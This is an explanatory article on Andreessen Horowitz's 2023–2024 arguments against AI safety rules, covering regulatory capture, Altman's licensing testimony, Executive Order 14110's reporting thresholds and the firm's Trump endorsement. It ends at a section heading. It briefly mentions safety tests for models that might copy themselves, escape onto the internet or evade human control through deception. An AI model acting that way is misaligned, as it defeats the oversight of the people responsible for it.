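# Andreessen Horowitz's "Little Tech Agenda" and its 2024 case against AI safety rules

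## The firm, its earlier arguments and the AI rules of 2023

Andreessen Horowitz, usually written a16z, is a Silicon Valley venture capital firm that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz founded in 2009. Andreessen had co-written Mosaic, the browser that popularized the web, and co-founded Netscape, where Horowitz worked before running his own software company. In July 2024 the two men published "The Little Tech Agenda", arguing that government policy, including AI rules, was protecting large established companies from startups, which they called "Little Tech". They also endorsed Donald Trump for president. After the election, Andreessen said that Biden officials had told him in May 2024 that they meant to confine AI to two or three companies under government control. Most of the agenda's reasoning was already in print by the end of 2023.

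### How the firm makes money

A venture capital firm buys shares in young private companies with money that pension funds, university endowments and wealthy families commit to a fund for about ten years. The firm typically charges around 2 percent of the fund each year as a management fee and keeps around 20 percent of any profit. A $1 billion fund that eventually returns $3 billion would earn the firm roughly $20 million a year in fees and $400 million in profit share. A few companies usually produce nearly all of the profit, because most startups in a portfolio fail or return little.

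Andreessen Horowitz is large for a venture capital firm. Thompson, the interviewer in Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI and How You Change the World*, singled out its "massive fund sizes" and the range of services it offers founders. In April 2024 the firm announced $7.2 billion of new funds, and it managed about $42 billion in total, according to estimates published that spring. The podcaster Harry Stebbings gave a figure of more than $90 billion when introducing Andreessen in a later interview, transcribed by Versolexis. That is a round number from a host's introduction, but it fits a firm that has roughly doubled in size since 2024.

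A fund like this needs new companies to grow very big, and to do so they must enter markets where established companies, or incumbents, already have customers, cash and lawyers. Two a16z partners, Casado and Wang (2023), wrote in *The Economic Case for Generative AI and Foundation Models* that most of the money AI had made so far had gone to large incumbents such as Google and Meta. They thought generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, might let startups threaten those incumbents. The firm was investing accordingly, so a rule that made entry expensive would have come at a bad time for it. TIME, citing The Information, counted 18 AI startups that a16z backed in 2022 and at least 10 more in 2023.

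Casado and Wang, however, were describing years in which the United States had almost no AI-specific regulation, so incumbents had evidently managed to dominate without help from such rules. A venture firm's interest in open markets can also change, because once one of its companies has become the incumbent, barriers to entry protect the value of the firm's own stake.

### Regulatory capture, and Baptists and bootleggers

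The economist George Stigler made the standard argument for distrusting regulation in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He proposed that, as a rule, an industry acquires regulation and shapes it for its own benefit. The usual view had been that the public demands regulation for its own protection. The state can do things no company can, such as forbidding a rival to open for business. Each established company gains enough from such a ban to pay for lobbying, while each customer loses too little to organise against it. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let a single new major airline start up since its creation in 1938. Economists use the term regulatory capture when rules come to serve the companies they govern, often by keeping competitors out.

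Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked in federal agencies, added an account of how such rules win support. His 1983 article in the magazine *Regulation* took its title, "Bootleggers and Baptists", from laws that banned the sale of liquor on Sundays. Baptists supported the ban because they thought drinking on the Sabbath was wrong, and bootleggers supported it because it closed their legal competitors for a day each week. The two groups never had to meet, and the Baptists gave politicians a reason they could state in public for a law that also benefited the bootleggers.

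The model is most useful for explaining why a rule takes one form when another would have served the stated purpose as well. In 1977, for example, environmental groups and producers of high-sulphur coal in the eastern United States both backed amendments to the Clean Air Act that in effect made new power plants install scrubbers, even if they burned cleaner western coal. The pollution was real and the environmentalists were sincerely concerned about it, but requiring scrubbers instead of allowing plants to rely on cleaner fuel protected the eastern mines. The presence of a bootlegger is therefore a reason to read the text of a rule and work out whom it burdens, but it does not settle whether the danger exists.

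### Licensing comes to the Senate

On May 4, 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris met the chief executives of Alphabet, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic at the White House to discuss the risks of AI. Alphabet and Microsoft were among the most valuable companies in the world. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, and Google had made a large investment in Anthropic. The White House did not invite Meta, whose board included Andreessen.

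Twelve days later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked Congress for licensing, which would require developers to get government permission before training or releasing a model. *Senate Hearing 118-037*, the official record, shows that Senator Lindsey Graham asked Altman whether the government should license the tools he was creating. Altman said yes, and that OpenAI had been calling for it. Senator John Kennedy then asked each witness for two or three reforms. Altman proposed a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. He also wanted audits by independent experts and safety tests that a model must pass before release, such as whether it can copy itself and escape onto the internet. Pillsbury, a law firm that summarised the hearing, listed Graham, a Republican, and the Democrats Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory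 Booker among the senators who supported a federal AI agency.

Altman's proposal closely resembles the kind of case Stigler described, though not in every detail. The head of the best-known company in a new market was asking the state to control who may enter it. But Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that he wanted the scheme for systems approaching artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most mental work, and not for what models could do at the time. Six days after the hearing, he and two colleagues wrote on OpenAI's website that companies and open-source projects should stay free to build models below a significant capability threshold without licences or audits.

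The other two witnesses also didn't fit the model. IBM, the oldest incumbent on the panel, opposed a new agency. Its representative, Christina Montgomery, wanted existing regulators to enforce rules for risky uses of AI, and conceded only that some tools might "potentially" need a licence. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI companies, supported a new agency and a safety review like the one for new drugs. But he also warned the senators about regulatory capture, and said that a heavy regulatory burden could leave only the big companies in the market.

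### Andreessen's two essays

Three weeks after the hearing, Andreessen (2023) published *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay of nearly 7,000 words arguing against the widespread alarm about AI. He said he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" about AI had reached Washington (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*).

Andreessen borrowed Yandle's two groups but used national Prohibition as his example instead of the Sunday laws. His Baptists are people who sincerely believe that AI threatens human existence. His bootleggers are chief executives, none of whom he named, who would make more money if regulation created "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" safe from startups and open-source competitors. He went further than Yandle by writing that anyone who receives a salary or a grant to warn about AI is probably a bootlegger, which put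 many of the Baptists in both groups. He also claimed that the bootleggers win, so that a reform ends in capture even when the Baptists are honest and "even when the Baptists are right".

If that last clause is true, a legislator can accept that the danger is real and still have reason to reject the rule. Andreessen supports it with one case, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which Congress passed after the financial crisis. He says reformers wanted to break up the "too big to fail" banks, but those banks co-opted the law and are now much larger.

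The big banks are larger, but some of that growth came from mergers during the crisis, before Dodd-Frank existed, and the law put its heaviest requirements on the biggest banks. The near disappearance of new banks after 2010 would have been better evidence for Andreessen. However, the Federal Reserve economists Robert Adams and Jacob Gramlich estimated in *Where Are All the New Banks?* (2016) that at least three quarters of the decline would have happened without any change in regulation, because of low interest rates and a weak economy. Capture may explain part of what happened to banking, but the banking case is weak support for the claim that bootleggers always win.

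He was more concrete about the mechanism on a podcast that summer. "Big companies basically want a government-protected cartel," he said, as Fortune (2023) quoted him, and described a business in which nobody can operate without fleets of lawyers, former officials on the payroll and compliance checklists. This is the most persuasive version of his case, because it requires no conspiracy. Much of the cost of compliance is fixed. A company with 100,000 employees can easily hire thirty lawyers, which a company with ten employees cannot do, so the same duty can be much harder for the small company to meet. How widely this argument applies depends on whether the rule covers the small company.

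Andreessen accepted that impugning motives is not enough, and most of the essay deals with the risks themselves. He called the idea that AI will decide to kill people a category error because, in his view, AI is mathematics and code, is not alive and has no goals. He added that people who worry about extinction offer no testable hypothesis. (Researchers on AI risk would answer that their argument does not require a living machine, only a system that pursues a badly chosen objective competently enough.) Of the five risks he listed, he agreed with one, that AI will help bad people do bad things, and he proposed to address it by enforcing existing criminal law and using AI for defence. He concluded that large AI companies should build as fast as they can but get no protection from competition, and that startups should get neither obstacles nor government help. He also wanted open-source AI to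 face "no regulatory barriers" and the United States to beat China.

The literary scholar Alan Jacobs, who annotated a copy of the essay, pointed out that Andreessen questions everyone's financial motives except his own, although he gets richer the more AI succeeds. The objection is fair, because by the essay's own test a venture capitalist who campaigns against AI rules is also a bootlegger, with sincere technological optimists as his Baptists. But neither Jacobs's objection nor Andreessen's argument about motives settles who is right about any particular rule.

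*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023), published in October, dealt less with AI policy than with growth, markets and energy, but it added a moral claim that the June essay had only approached. Andreessen argued that AI can save lives, through medicine and safer cars among other things, so slowing it down causes deaths, and he called deaths that AI would have prevented "a form of murder". This argument holds only if delay has no benefits, so the manifesto depends on the June essay's dismissal of catastrophic risk. If fast development also carries some chance of mass death, delay could save lives as well as lose them, and the two effects have to be weighed against each other.

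His tone toward the Baptists had also changed. In June he had described them as naive people being used by cynics. In the manifesto he listed "existential risk", "tech ethics", "trust and safety" and "risk management" among the names of a sixty-year "demoralization campaign" against technology, though he insisted that his enemies were bad ideas, not bad people. His list of enemies also included regulatory capture, monopolies, cartels and the precautionary principle, the doctrine that a new technology should wait until its makers can show it is safe. He blamed that principle for stopping the spread of nuclear power, which he called perhaps the most catastrophic Western mistake of his lifetime.

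### What the government actually required

Between the two essays, on July 21, 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments at the White House's request. They agreed to test models for dangerous abilities before release, with outside experts taking part, to guard unreleased models against theft, and to develop ways of marking AI-generated content. Eight more companies joined in September. The commitments applied only to the companies that made them, so other startups had no obligations under them.

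Binding duties began with President Biden's Executive Order 14110 ("the 2023 executive order"). Biden signed it on October 30, 2023, two weeks after the manifesto, and Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Most of the order instructs federal agencies. Section 4.2 matters most for the argument about startups. It required the Secretary of Commerce to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry, to make certain companies send the government information (Federal Register, 2023).

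The order set compute thresholds, amounts of computing power above which a duty applies. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation by a computer, and the total used in training is a rough measure of how big a model is. Until the Secretary defined something better, the thresholds were these:

| What crossed the line | Threshold | What the company had to report |
|---|---|---|
| A model | More than 10^26 FLOP in training | Training plans and security, who holds the trained parameters and how they protect them, results of safety tests |
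| A model trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 FLOP in training | The same |
| A computing cluster in one data centre | Capacity of 10^20 FLOP per second, with very fast internal links | Its existence, location and total computing power |

A cluster would have needed about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, then the leading AI processor, to reach the threshold at the numerical precision then common in training. At full capacity, it would have taken 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or eleven and a half days, to reach the general threshold for a model. At a more realistic 40 percent of capacity, it would have taken about a month. No model then available to the public was known to have used that much computation.

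A company above the threshold had to file reports, but it did not need permission or have to pass a test, and section 4.2 gave the Commerce Department no power to stop a training run or a release. The order let the government know who was building the most capable models, but it did not control entry in Stigler's sense. The agency Altman had asked for in May would have done so by deciding who could build them.

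The order also placed no special restrictions on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Section 4.6 cites both their "substantial benefits to innovation" and their substantial security risks. It required the Commerce Department to consult the public and send the president a report with recommendations within 270 days.

Someone who shared Andreessen's suspicions could still object to parts of the order. The Secretary could redefine the thresholds without going back to Congress, and a register of large models and clusters would be useful to a later licensing agency. The consultation on open weights could have led to a recommendation to restrict them. Another section set up an advisory board on AI safety and security with seats for industry experts, and Stigler would have expected the biggest companies to fill those seats. But these are worries about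 what the order might lead to, and section 4.2 itself required nothing of a small company with a small model.

### The firm enters electoral politics

Six weeks later, on December 14, Horowitz (2023) announced in *Politics and the Future* that a16z would "for the first time" get involved in politics by supporting candidates who shared its view of technology. Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz to Back Pro-Tech Political Candidates* (2023) also reported that this was the firm's first financial support for candidates. Horowitz justified the move with a short version of the capture argument. He wrote that Big Tech was already well represented in Washington and was interested in regulatory capture and preserving its monopolies, so startups needed a voice of their own.

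On AI, Horowitz wanted government to make systems obey the law "without regulating math, FLOPs, methods of R&D". He did not mention the executive order, but it had counted FLOPs only six weeks earlier, so his objection to regulating them seems unlikely to be a coincidence. He supported some regulation in other fields. He praised the internet rules of the 1990s and asked for clear rules for cryptocurrency, in which the firm was also heavily invested, but called the regulation of nuclear power a disaster, as Andreessen had. He thought the law should govern what people do with AI and leave its development alone. Although the firm had cast itself as the champion of startups, this was close to the position that IBM, an incumbent, had taken before the Senate in May.

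Horowitz described the firm's partners as "non-partisan, one issue voters". He said they would support candidates who favored an optimistic future built on technology and oppose any who wanted to "choke off important technologies", and that all their donations would go to those two purposes. *Parsing the Political Project of Techno-Optimism*, a critical essay published by Tech Policy Press the following week, treated the announcement as confirmation that the firm's optimism served its investments, with the political aim of keeping taxes on venture profits and regulation of venture investments as low as possible.

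## The Little Tech Agenda of July 2024

In *The Little Tech Agenda*, the document of about 1,200 words that gave the firm's campaign its name, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) wrote that bad government policy had become the biggest threat to technology startups. They promised to support politicians who helped startups and oppose those who didn't, regardless of their party or their positions on other issues. Eleven days later the two men endorsed Trump, and Horowitz called him the right choice for Little Tech, according to Fortune's *Andreessen Horowitz founders endorse Trump* (2024). The following January, in *The 'Little Tech Agenda' Becomes a Manifesto for Trump 2.0*, Clark (2025) advised anyone who wanted to predict the new administration's policies to study the agenda before anything Trump had said.

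### The argument

Andreessen and Horowitz begin by arguing that the United States led the twentieth century because it was ahead in technology, economic output and military strength, each of which supports the other two. They call startups the "vanguard" of American technology, from Edison and Ford to SpaceX and Tesla.

A startup can design a product from nothing, but it has to compete with companies that have better-known brands, more customers and more money. The two men argue that regulatory capture adds to this disadvantage. Successful companies began as startups, but once on top they "pull the rope ladder up behind them" by seeking laws that newcomers cannot meet. The two men say that this has produced monopolies and cartels "in market after market", and that the economy stagnates because protected companies have little reason to improve. As evidence, "The Little Tech Agenda" cites productivity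 growth, which is lower than before the 1970s, and high prices in education, health care and housing. It concludes that the country should encourage startups and stop big companies from turning the government against them.

In 2023 Andreessen mainly used the capture argument against AI rules. In "The Little Tech Agenda," he and Horowitz apply it to the whole economy and tie it to national strength. In their view, a rule that burdens startups also endangers the country.

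They then give six examples of a government "far more hostile" to startups than it used to be:

- Agencies have used investigations, prosecutions and threats against new industries such as blockchain.
- Agencies are getting permission to do the same to AI.
- Agencies are pressing banks to cut off startups and founders they dislike.
- Agencies are blocking big companies from buying startups.
- Federal buyers, especially in defence and intelligence, favour big incumbents.
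- The government has proposed a tax on unrealised capital gains, which are increases in the value of assets that the owner has not sold.

Only the complaint about federal buyers fits the preceding argument that incumbents use the government to keep startups out. When an agency blocks an acquisition, the big company loses too. The other four complaints are about officials acting against startups or their investors, and Andreessen and Horowitz do not name an incumbent that asked them to. These may all have been bad policies, but the capture argument does not show that they were.

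"The Little Tech Agenda" calls for a manufacturing sector rebuilt around automation and AI, new defence companies that build autonomous and AI-based systems, and regulatory reform in health care, education and housing. It also calls for more high-skilled immigration, environmental reform to allow more nuclear power, and a government-wide effort to help American technology companies succeed abroad against China and the European Union.

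None of this would restrain a large technology company. The agenda does not call for an antitrust case against Google, for example, or for a rule that would give startups fairer access to Apple's app store. The technology critic Paris Marx, writing in Disconnect that July, concluded that Andreessen and Horowitz were angry at established companies in industries Silicon Valley had not yet managed to enter, not really at Big Tech. Y Combinator, which invests small sums in very young companies, ran a quite different Little Tech campaign in Washington in April 2025. Gazetteer SF's *Mr. Tan goes to Washington* reports that the speakers included Lina Khan, who had led antitrust enforcement at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) under Biden. It also reports that Y Combinator's chief executive, Garry Tan, told senators that Apple's "monopolistic control" kept the best AI tools from its customers.

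### How little of it concerns AI

"The Little Tech Agenda" mentions AI in one complaint and in two of the policies it proposes, which cover factories and weapons. In the complaint, Andreessen and Horowitz write that agencies "are being green lit in real time" to treat AI the way they had treated blockchain. They do not say which agencies, who was giving permission or what the permission allowed.

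"The Little Tech Agenda" does not name any AI rule, although the 2023 executive order on AI had been in force for eight months. SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models, had already passed the state senate. The Revolving Door Project, a group critical of corporate influence on government, reports that a16z paid one lobbying firm $129,750 in 2023 and 2024 to work against that bill.

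The version of the agenda posted on X has a footnote, but it links to Horowitz's December 2023 post announcing the firm's political spending. He wrote there that AI "must not be choked off in its infancy", again without naming a rule.

"The Little Tech Agenda" does not discuss AI risk. Andreessen had discussed it at length in 2023 and had an answer for worried readers, but the agenda gives them no reason to think that AI is safe enough to leave unregulated.

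The comparison with blockchain doesn't clarify what they were objecting to. The Securities and Exchange Commission had sued cryptocurrency companies, including the a16z-backed exchange Coinbase, under securities laws from the 1930s. The nearest equivalent in AI was probably the FTC, which was using long-standing powers against deceptive business practices. *The “Little Tech Agenda” is Just Self-Serving Nonsense* (Karpf, 2024) quoted a memo from that June in which the FTC warned companies not to misrepresent what their AI could do and listed cases it had already brought. Dave Karpf, who studies digital politics at George Washington University, took this to be the kind of enforcement that a16z was fighting.

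If so, the firm later changed its position. Matt Perault, its head of AI policy, said in a February 2025 interview that the ban on unfair and deceptive practices has no exception for AI (Frazier, Perault and Patja, *Matt Perault on the Little Tech Agenda*, 2025). He wanted enforcement agencies to have more money and technical knowledge so they could apply such laws. Andreessen and Horowitz did not say whether their 2024 complaint was about something else, such as the executive order.

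### The historical claims

The claim that productivity growth has slowed is correct. Output per hour in American business grew by about 2.8 percent a year from 1947 to 1973 and by about 1.5 percent a year from 2007 to 2019, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. But the slowdown began in the early 1970s, and growth did not recover when Congress opened airlines and trucking to new competitors at the end of that decade. Growth picked up from about 1995 to 2005, as businesses adopted computers and the internet, and then fell again. Economists still argue about the causes, and capture is at best one of several. Karpf questioned investors' motives by asking why decades of low growth and soaring venture wealth had become a problem only when they began to worry about their portfolios, but he is right that the timing does not fit.

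The prices of housing, education and health care are weaker evidence of regulatory capture than Andreessen and Horowitz suggest when they call them "sure signs" of it. Teaching and nursing take about as many hours as they did fifty years ago, so they tend to become more expensive as wages rise in the rest of the economy, even without capture. Rules against building do make housing scarce, but they mostly protect existing homeowners, not companies. Marx pointed out that Andreessen had himself opposed a housing development in Atherton, a wealthy town in California.

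Startups developed many important American products, but the claim that they have "always" been the vanguard is too strong. Bell Labs, which invented the transistor in 1947, belonged to AT&T, a regulated telephone monopoly. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, when Google was already one of the world's largest companies. Andreessen co-wrote the Mosaic web browser at a federally funded computing centre at the University of Illinois.

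Karpf and Marx both object that the government also paid for much of what startups achieved. SpaceX was close to running out of money in 2008 when NASA gave it a $1.6 billion contract to supply the International Space Station, and Tesla borrowed $465 million from the Department of Energy in 2010. Andreessen and Horowitz credit public research funding and university, government and corporate labs, but only in passing. The history supports the government funding research and buying from young companies at least as well as it supports the government staying out of the way. It also makes the complaint about defence contracts look dated. Marx noted that SpaceX was hardly an incumbent when it began to win major contracts, and that the military was already working with many smaller firms.

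The Little Tech Agenda exaggerated when it said that a tax on unrealised gains would "absolutely kill" both startups and venture capital. Biden's proposed tax would have applied to people worth more than $100 million. Those whose wealth was mostly in assets they could not easily sell, such as shares in a private company, could have postponed much of the tax in return for a charge. The tax would have applied to Andreessen and might have made some wealthy people less willing to invest in startups, but very few founders of young companies would have owed anything.

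### Whether the argument reaches safety rules

Even if all of this history were right, the argument would apply only to laws that incumbents seek in order to keep startups out. Altman's licensing proposal fits that description fairly well, but a safety rule that legislators write over the objections of the largest AI companies does not.

In an interview published as the Technology Policy Institute's *Little Tech, Big Challenges* (2025), Perault added a premise that would extend the argument, that complex rules cost a small company more, relative to its size, than a large one. Andreessen had made this point about lawyers in 2023, but Perault could give examples. He had worked at Facebook, where the policy team grew to hundreds of people. Some of a16z's companies have no general counsel, and the general counsel of another told him that he was the entire legal team. Perault told Frazier that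 audits are expensive even apart from the auditor's fee, because someone inside the company has to arrange the meetings, find the documents and explain how everything works.

On this view, what matters about a rule is which companies it applies to, not who wrote it or why, so the argument is much weaker against a rule that exempts small companies. Perault answered that exemptions are hard to design for AI. An AI startup needs a lot of money for computing from the beginning, so a company with few employees can look large if the law measures its investment or market value. That is a good reason to choose the measure carefully, but a weak reason to do without a threshold.

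He also argued that the law should regulate harmful uses of AI rather than model development, because slowing development does not directly protect anyone. This approach works best for harms such as fraud, where a court can punish the offender and compensate the victim. It works less well when the harm is irreversible. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, prosecution afterwards would be a poor substitute for testing the model before release. Perault accepted that rules on development might bring some safety, but thought the benefits of AI would outweigh its harms. Whether he is right depends on how large the dangers are, which the agenda does not discuss.

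### Selling startups to large companies

It is strange to blame incumbents and also complain that the government stops them from buying potential rivals. Karpf mocked this inconsistency in 2024, and in 2025 he told Gazetteer SF that the campaign was "not really about competition" but about exits, the sales or stock market listings that let investors turn their shares into cash.

There is a respectable case for the complaint. Perault said that investors fund startups because they expect an exit, so fewer startups will get funding if the government closes off the most common one. But companies sometimes buy startups to shut them down. The economists Colleen Cunningham, Florian Ederer and Song Ma estimated in *Killer Acquisitions* (2021) that this was the purpose of 5 to 7 percent of the drug industry acquisitions they studied. When Frazier asked Perault how to balance the two concerns, he said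 he saw no conflict, because the government should allow mergers that help competition and challenge those that harm it. Almost everyone in antitrust would agree with that, but they disagree about which mergers harm competition. Andreessen and Horowitz called the government's decisions punitive without discussing any cases.

In one such case, Andreessen was connected to both companies. The FTC sued in 2022 to stop Meta from buying Within, which made a virtual-reality fitness app. A16z had invested in Within, and Andreessen sat on Meta's board. A judge refused to block the purchase, and Meta completed it in early 2023. Meyer (2023), in *AI is exposing awkward ties on Meta and Microsoft boards*, reported that Andreessen held less than 3 percent of Within. Meta told its shareholders that the connection did not interfere with his independent judgment, but did not say whether he had stayed out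 of the board's discussions of the deal.

Such sales have since become extremely valuable to the firm. In August 2026 SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor, which makes AI tools for programmers, for $60 billion in stock, and the payments company Stripe agreed to buy OpenRouter, a marketplace for language models, for around $8 billion. Newcomer's *Everyone Wants to Claim Credit for Cursor & OpenRouter* valued a16z's shares in the two startups at more than $8 billion, roughly 25 times the approximately $320 million it had invested. The firm also owned shares in both buyers.

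### Who counts as little

Andreessen and Horowitz define Little Tech as technology startups, in contrast to Big Tech incumbents. They set no limit on size, so the term can include very large companies in which their firm has invested. By the end of 2023, according to Meyer, a16z had joined funding rounds worth hundreds of millions of dollars in OpenAI, the French developer Mistral and the chatbot company Character AI. In May 2024, six weeks before the agenda, it joined a $6 billion round for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, at a valuation of $24 billion. A later profile, Not Boring's *a16z*, counted the firm as an investor in 10 of the 15 most valuable private companies, including the self-driving car company Waymo, which Alphabet controls.

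A company like xAI is a startup because it is young, but it can afford as many lawyers as it needs. The argument about compliance costs applies to founders with no general counsel, not to a16z's best-known AI investments.

These investments also complicate the charge of self-interest. Karpf called the agenda a "VC wish list" and wrote that the firm opposes Big Tech only where it competes with the firm's own startups. But a16z owned part of OpenAI, whose chief executive had asked for licensing. Licensing would have made those shares more valuable if it protected the leading AI companies from competition, yet the firm opposed it. The firm may have expected to earn more from its many smaller companies, or it may have believed what it said, and an outsider cannot easily tell which without knowing the size of each stake.

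Andreessen's seat on Meta's board is harder to reconcile with the label. He has been a director since June 2008, according to Meta's *Leadership and Governance*, and *Meta AGM Results* shows that he won 95.9 percent of the vote at the 2026 annual meeting. Meta was worth more than a trillion dollars when he and Horowitz published the agenda. Charles Elson, a corporate governance specialist, told Meyer that nobody can sit on a company's board and compete with it. David Berger, a Silicon Valley lawyer, replied that such overlaps have helped the region grow by spreading knowledge, but admitted that they also carry a risk of monopoly.

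On AI policy, Meta and a16z had similar interests. Meta was releasing its Llama models with open weights, so it had as much reason as any startup to fear restrictions on them. Gary Shapiro, who heads the Consumer Technology Association, a trade group, said in January 2025 that Big Tech and Little Tech agree except in "some extremely narrow areas". Perault said that he does not think of Little Tech as adversarial to Big Tech, and cited a statement on AI and startups that Andreessen and Horowitz had published with Microsoft's leaders. A16z's *New AI Policy Update on Safety, Censorship, Unexpected Risks* names those leaders as Satya Nadella and Brad Smith.

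*Andreessen Horowitz DOJ probe* (Stan, 2026) reported that antitrust officials at the Justice Department were investigating whether a16z's partners improperly sit on the boards of competing companies. Horowitz is a director of Databricks and Casado of Fivetran, and both companies sell software for handling large amounts of data. The department had not made a final decision and could still close the case without acting.

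### The case for a self-interested advocate

Most of Karpf's essay is about motive, but an argument does not become false because the person making it stands to profit. If a rule would take up half the working time of a ten-person company, that is true no matter who points it out. Andreessen did not apply this standard in 2023, when he dismissed people who received salaries or grants for warning about AI as probable bootleggers.

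Perault conceded that a16z is "a strange voice" for small companies, since it is not a founder and an engineer, but he asked who else would speak for them. Founders who are unsure whether their company will survive do not have time to visit congressional staff every month. Charles Hudson, who runs the early-stage investment firm Precursor Ventures, told Gazetteer SF that the priorities of the largest tech companies have diverged from those of startups. Perault's answer is a good one, and Stigler's theory supports it. Startups that do not exist yet cannot lobby, and an investor who expects to own part of many of them is among the few people with a reason to pay for their defence.

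The two men were also right that big companies have far more lobbyists. The Revolving Door Project reports that a16z spent $6.24 million on federal lobbying from 2023 through 2025. Meta spent about $24 million in 2024 alone.

By July 2024, according to Karpf, the firm had put nearly $50 million into political committees in about seven months. Most of it went to Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main political committee, which spent $10 million against Representative Katie Porter and $2 million against Representative Jamaal Bowman in their primaries. The complaint that startups "do not show up" in Washington was therefore already out of date for their richest investors. It is even more out of date now that Andreessen has a seat on the Defense Policy Board, which advises the Pentagon (Stanciuc, 2026, *Marc Andreessen joins the Pentagon’s board, and the old line blurs*).

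It is less clear whether the founders chose the policies a16z advocates on their behalf. When the Technology Policy Institute's president compared Perault's job to a trade association's, Perault said that the firm listens to its companies but does not seek consensus among them, because some have short-term interests that conflict with what a16z thinks is best for the market in the long run.

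## The endorsement of Trump

In the agenda, Andreessen and Horowitz promised to judge politicians by what they did for startups, whatever their party. On July 16, 2024, Horowitz and Andreessen (2024) applied that test to the presidential election in *Trump Vs. Biden*, a 90-minute episode of their podcast, and chose Trump. Horowitz and Andreessen both described themselves as long-time Democrats, and Horowitz apologised to his mother on air. Biden was still the Democratic candidate, and a gunman had wounded Trump at a rally in Pennsylvania three days before the episode.

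Andreessen and Horowitz gave tax, AI and crypto as their three main reasons for endorsing Trump. Andreessen conceded that most voters would consider these issues "subsidiary", as Lopatto noted in *The moral bankruptcy of Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*, a hostile article in The Verge. They spent about 25 minutes of the episode on AI (including short discussions of biotech and military technology), 15 on crypto and 13 on tax, according to the chapter times that The Ben & Marc Show (2024) published with it. But Horowitz called crypto "probably the most emotional topic", and Andreessen said tax was the deciding issue for him.

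### The tax

Biden proposed a 25 percent tax on the unrealised gains of people with more than $100 million in wealth. Andreessen objected that a startup's shares have no market price, so the government would value them at whatever investors paid in the latest funding round. Suppose that price makes a startup worth $1 billion, and its founder, who paid almost nothing for her shares, owns 20 percent. She has $200 million on paper and perhaps a modest salary. On Andreessen's reading, she would owe about $50 million in cash and have to sell part of the company to pay it. He said this made startups "completely implausible", because a talented person would do better to take a salary at Google. He also expected politicians to lower the threshold and raise the rate over time.

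The example is weaker than it sounds because Biden's proposal would have let a founder in this position postpone much of the tax. The worry that such a tax would spread is more reasonable, since the federal income tax began in 1913 with a top rate of 7 percent and reached 77 percent within five years. Even so, Horowitz admitted that the proposal "probably won't get all the way through the system". Biden had been proposing versions of it since March 2022, and Congress had not passed one even while Democrats controlled both houses.

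Andreessen nevertheless called the tax proposal "the final straw" and "the thing that tipped me hard on top of everything else", according to Fortune. After the election, he said that the May 2024 meetings about AI had decided the matter. The two statements are partly compatible, since "everything else" must have included AI, which he had just discussed at length. But he made the first statement only two months after the meetings, to an audience he wanted to persuade, and still gave tax the deciding role. He also made it within days of endorsing Trump, so it is better evidence of his reasons than what he said months later. It suggests that AI was one important reason among several.

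### The case about AI

Both men were angry about the 2023 executive order. Andreessen said that the administration was going to "enshrine basically an OPEC of AI straight out of the gate". (OPEC is a group of oil-exporting countries that coordinate production to influence prices.) He asked whether officials didn't understand what they were doing or were creating a cartel on purpose. He said they believed that only two or three companies mattered and would make those companies "permanent monopolies", destroying the startups below them. Horowitz said that Little Tech "will be snuffed out by this kind of regulation".

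This was wrong as a description of the order. The podcast's chapter list refers to an "Executive Order limiting math operations in AI", but the order didn't limit computation. It only required companies above its thresholds to file reports. Nothing in it would have let AI companies hold back supply as OPEC's members do. The charge makes more sense as a prediction of what the administration would do next, but then it depends on what officials had told the two men in private.

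Andreessen and Horowitz proposed regulating the applications of AI rather than the technology itself, as Horowitz had argued the previous December. They said they had told the administration that rules on the technology would lead to bans on mathematics. They also mentioned in passing the officials' replies about classifying mathematics and about how few companies could build large models. Andreessen later focused on those replies in his accounts of the May meetings.

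Horowitz defended this position with a comparison to cars, which Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* quotes. He imagined a government outlawing the first cars because somebody might one day build one that goes 500 miles an hour and that nobody can control. He thought regulators should wait until "things start happening that do need regulation".

The history of car regulation gives him some support. US federal safety standards for new cars date from the late 1960s, about sixty years after the Model T, and by then regulators knew a good deal about how people died in crashes. Rules written in 1908 would probably have concentrated on the wrong dangers. But those standards apply to the car's design, and manufacturers must certify that a model meets them before they sell it. Governments regulate drivers as well, so the example does not show that rules on use alone are enough.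 He also treats the order as a ban. A closer equivalent would be requiring the maker of an unusually fast car to report its crash test results to the government, which is one way for regulators to learn what they need to know before they write stricter rules.

Horowitz thought the government was worried about "a sentient model", and said that nobody had built anything on the way to sentience. He complained that people with this worry would take AI tutors away from children. The order was about models that might help amateurs make biological or chemical weapons, carry out powerful cyberattacks, or escape human control through deception, none of which requires sentience. A company that built a tutor on one of the models available in 2024 would have had nothing to report under the order.

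The two men also cited competition with China. Horowitz said Trump had told them over dinner, "Look, AI is very scary, but we absolutely have to win", because the world would be very bad if China won. Horowitz thought this simple view was more correct than the White House's complicated one. He also said the precautionary principle had eliminated almost all innovation in Europe. However, the European Union's AI Act had not yet come into force, so it cannot explain why Europe had fallen behind.

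Trump's argument is odd for Andreessen and Horowitz to adopt. He began by saying that AI is very scary, whereas Andreessen had spent most of his June 2023 essay arguing that it isn't. A race with China also doesn't favour small companies in particular. A president who cared only about winning might reasonably give the most help to the few firms with the most computing power, the outcome they said they feared from Biden. The argument counts against rules that would slow American companies down, but they did not explain how filing reports would slow them down.

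### Crypto, and a subject they left out
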